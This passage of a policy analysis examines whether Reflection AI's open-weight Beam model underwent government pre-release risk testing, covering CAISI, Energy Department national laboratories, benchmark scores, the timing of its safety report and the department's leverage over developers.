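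Other developers prepare similarly. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reported that Reflection launched with more than 40 partners, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Two companies were already adapting Nvidia's latest open models to financial documents. A developer that can prepare dozens of businesses for a launch probably has time to send the model to CAISI.

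### Reflection AI and the national laboratories

Reflection has no known agreement with CAISI but works with the government in other ways. It raised $2 billion in 2025 to build open models, as described in Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence Accessible to All*. Beam was the first one the public could download.

Reflection unveiled Beam on October 5, 2026, and offered selected users early access. It was still finishing its red-teaming then, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). It published the weights 11 days later. UK AISI and CAISI had published hacking results for Kimi K3 a week after its hosted launch, so they could have tested Beam similarly before then. Neither appears to have published results for Beam.

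CAISI would probably have found Beam less worrying than the best Chinese open models. Help Net Security reported that Beam scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, just behind GLM-5.2 at 81.0. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.6. FutureSearch ranks Beam tenth among open-weight models on a general index, 16 points behind the leader. But these results mostly measure general ability, and the tests of Kimi K3 showed that a model's hacking ability can be quite different from its general ability.

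Beam's training also raised questions for a tester, because the model's scores were still rising when Reflection ended its four weeks of reinforcement learning. Someone else could therefore continue the training and get a stronger model. Reflection used about 10,500 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, so a run of that size is beyond most criminals but not beyond a large foreign lab.

The model also picked up skills that Reflection had not directly trained. It got better at browsing during a phase that included no browsing tasks, and once it had web access, it started sending questions to other language models. So a tester can't rely on a developer's list of training tasks to predict what the model might do. This is especially true for hacking, where a model that can query other models may get further than it would alone.

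Reflection had planned to publish its safety results with Beam's weights. The report described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026) came out on November 5, almost three weeks after the weights. It covered tests involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Reflection rated Beam's added risk as "limited" in each of the four categories it assessed.

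The company said outside evaluators had helped with the tests, but Broadband Breakfast does not identify them. They could have included CAISI, but a private firm seems more likely, because a company that wants government customers would have good reason to advertise CAISI's involvement.

Under its safety framework, Reflection releases models openly by default but would consider withholding one whose severe risks could not be reversed after release. It has offered Laser, a separate tool for testing cyber defenses, only to vetted organizations. There is no sign, however, that Reflection has promised to let the government test its models before release.

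Reflection also has contacts in Washington. Broadband Breakfast reports that Rachel Appleton, who leads Reflection's government relations in the Americas, used to lead federal affairs at Anthropic. There she urged Congress to require transparency from developers of advanced models. She presumably knows how to reach CAISI, which someone at a smaller start-up may not.

Reflection's main government partnership is with the Energy Department. In May 2026 the two announced that they would work together on the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific research with AI. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* reported that Reflection would provide models to the department's 17 national laboratories and use the department's computing power.

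Other accounts make the arrangement sound less settled. Broadband Breakfast describes it as an agreement to explore collaboration, and FutureSearch lists it among several memoranda with no price. It is also unclear whether any of the laboratories received Beam before its public release.

None of these accounts mentions a risk test. The laboratories want models that scientists can adapt to their own data and research. A chemist who adapts Beam to predict how a material behaves will learn whether it is good at chemistry, but she has no particular reason to test whether it could help a beginner make a nerve agent.

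The department could arrange a risk test fairly easily. Ten of its laboratories were among the first members of the TRAINS Taskforce, so it already employs people with relevant expertise. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, told Axios that "scientists need full access to the model" to understand and customize it. Testers need full access for the same reason, and Reflection was already offering it to the laboratories.

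The Energy Department may also have more bargaining power than CAISI. Reflection wants the department's computers and endorsement, so the department could ask for a risk test as part of the deal. This would not require a new law or a general rule for open models, but it would apply only to developers that want something from the department.

Reflection also has an agreement with the Pentagon for the use of its AI in classified environments. The Pentagon presumably checks whether such software is safe for its own staff to use, but passing that check provides little reassurance that a stranger couldn't use the model to do harm.

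None of the developers of these ten models appears to have said publicly whether it would submit its next open model to the government. FutureSearch's forecaster treated the White House exemption as removing an obstacle to Reflection's release, even though the review was already voluntary. Reflection may soon have to decide again whether to submit a model, because it plans to release a larger one in early 2027, according to a report in The Information cited by FutureSearch.
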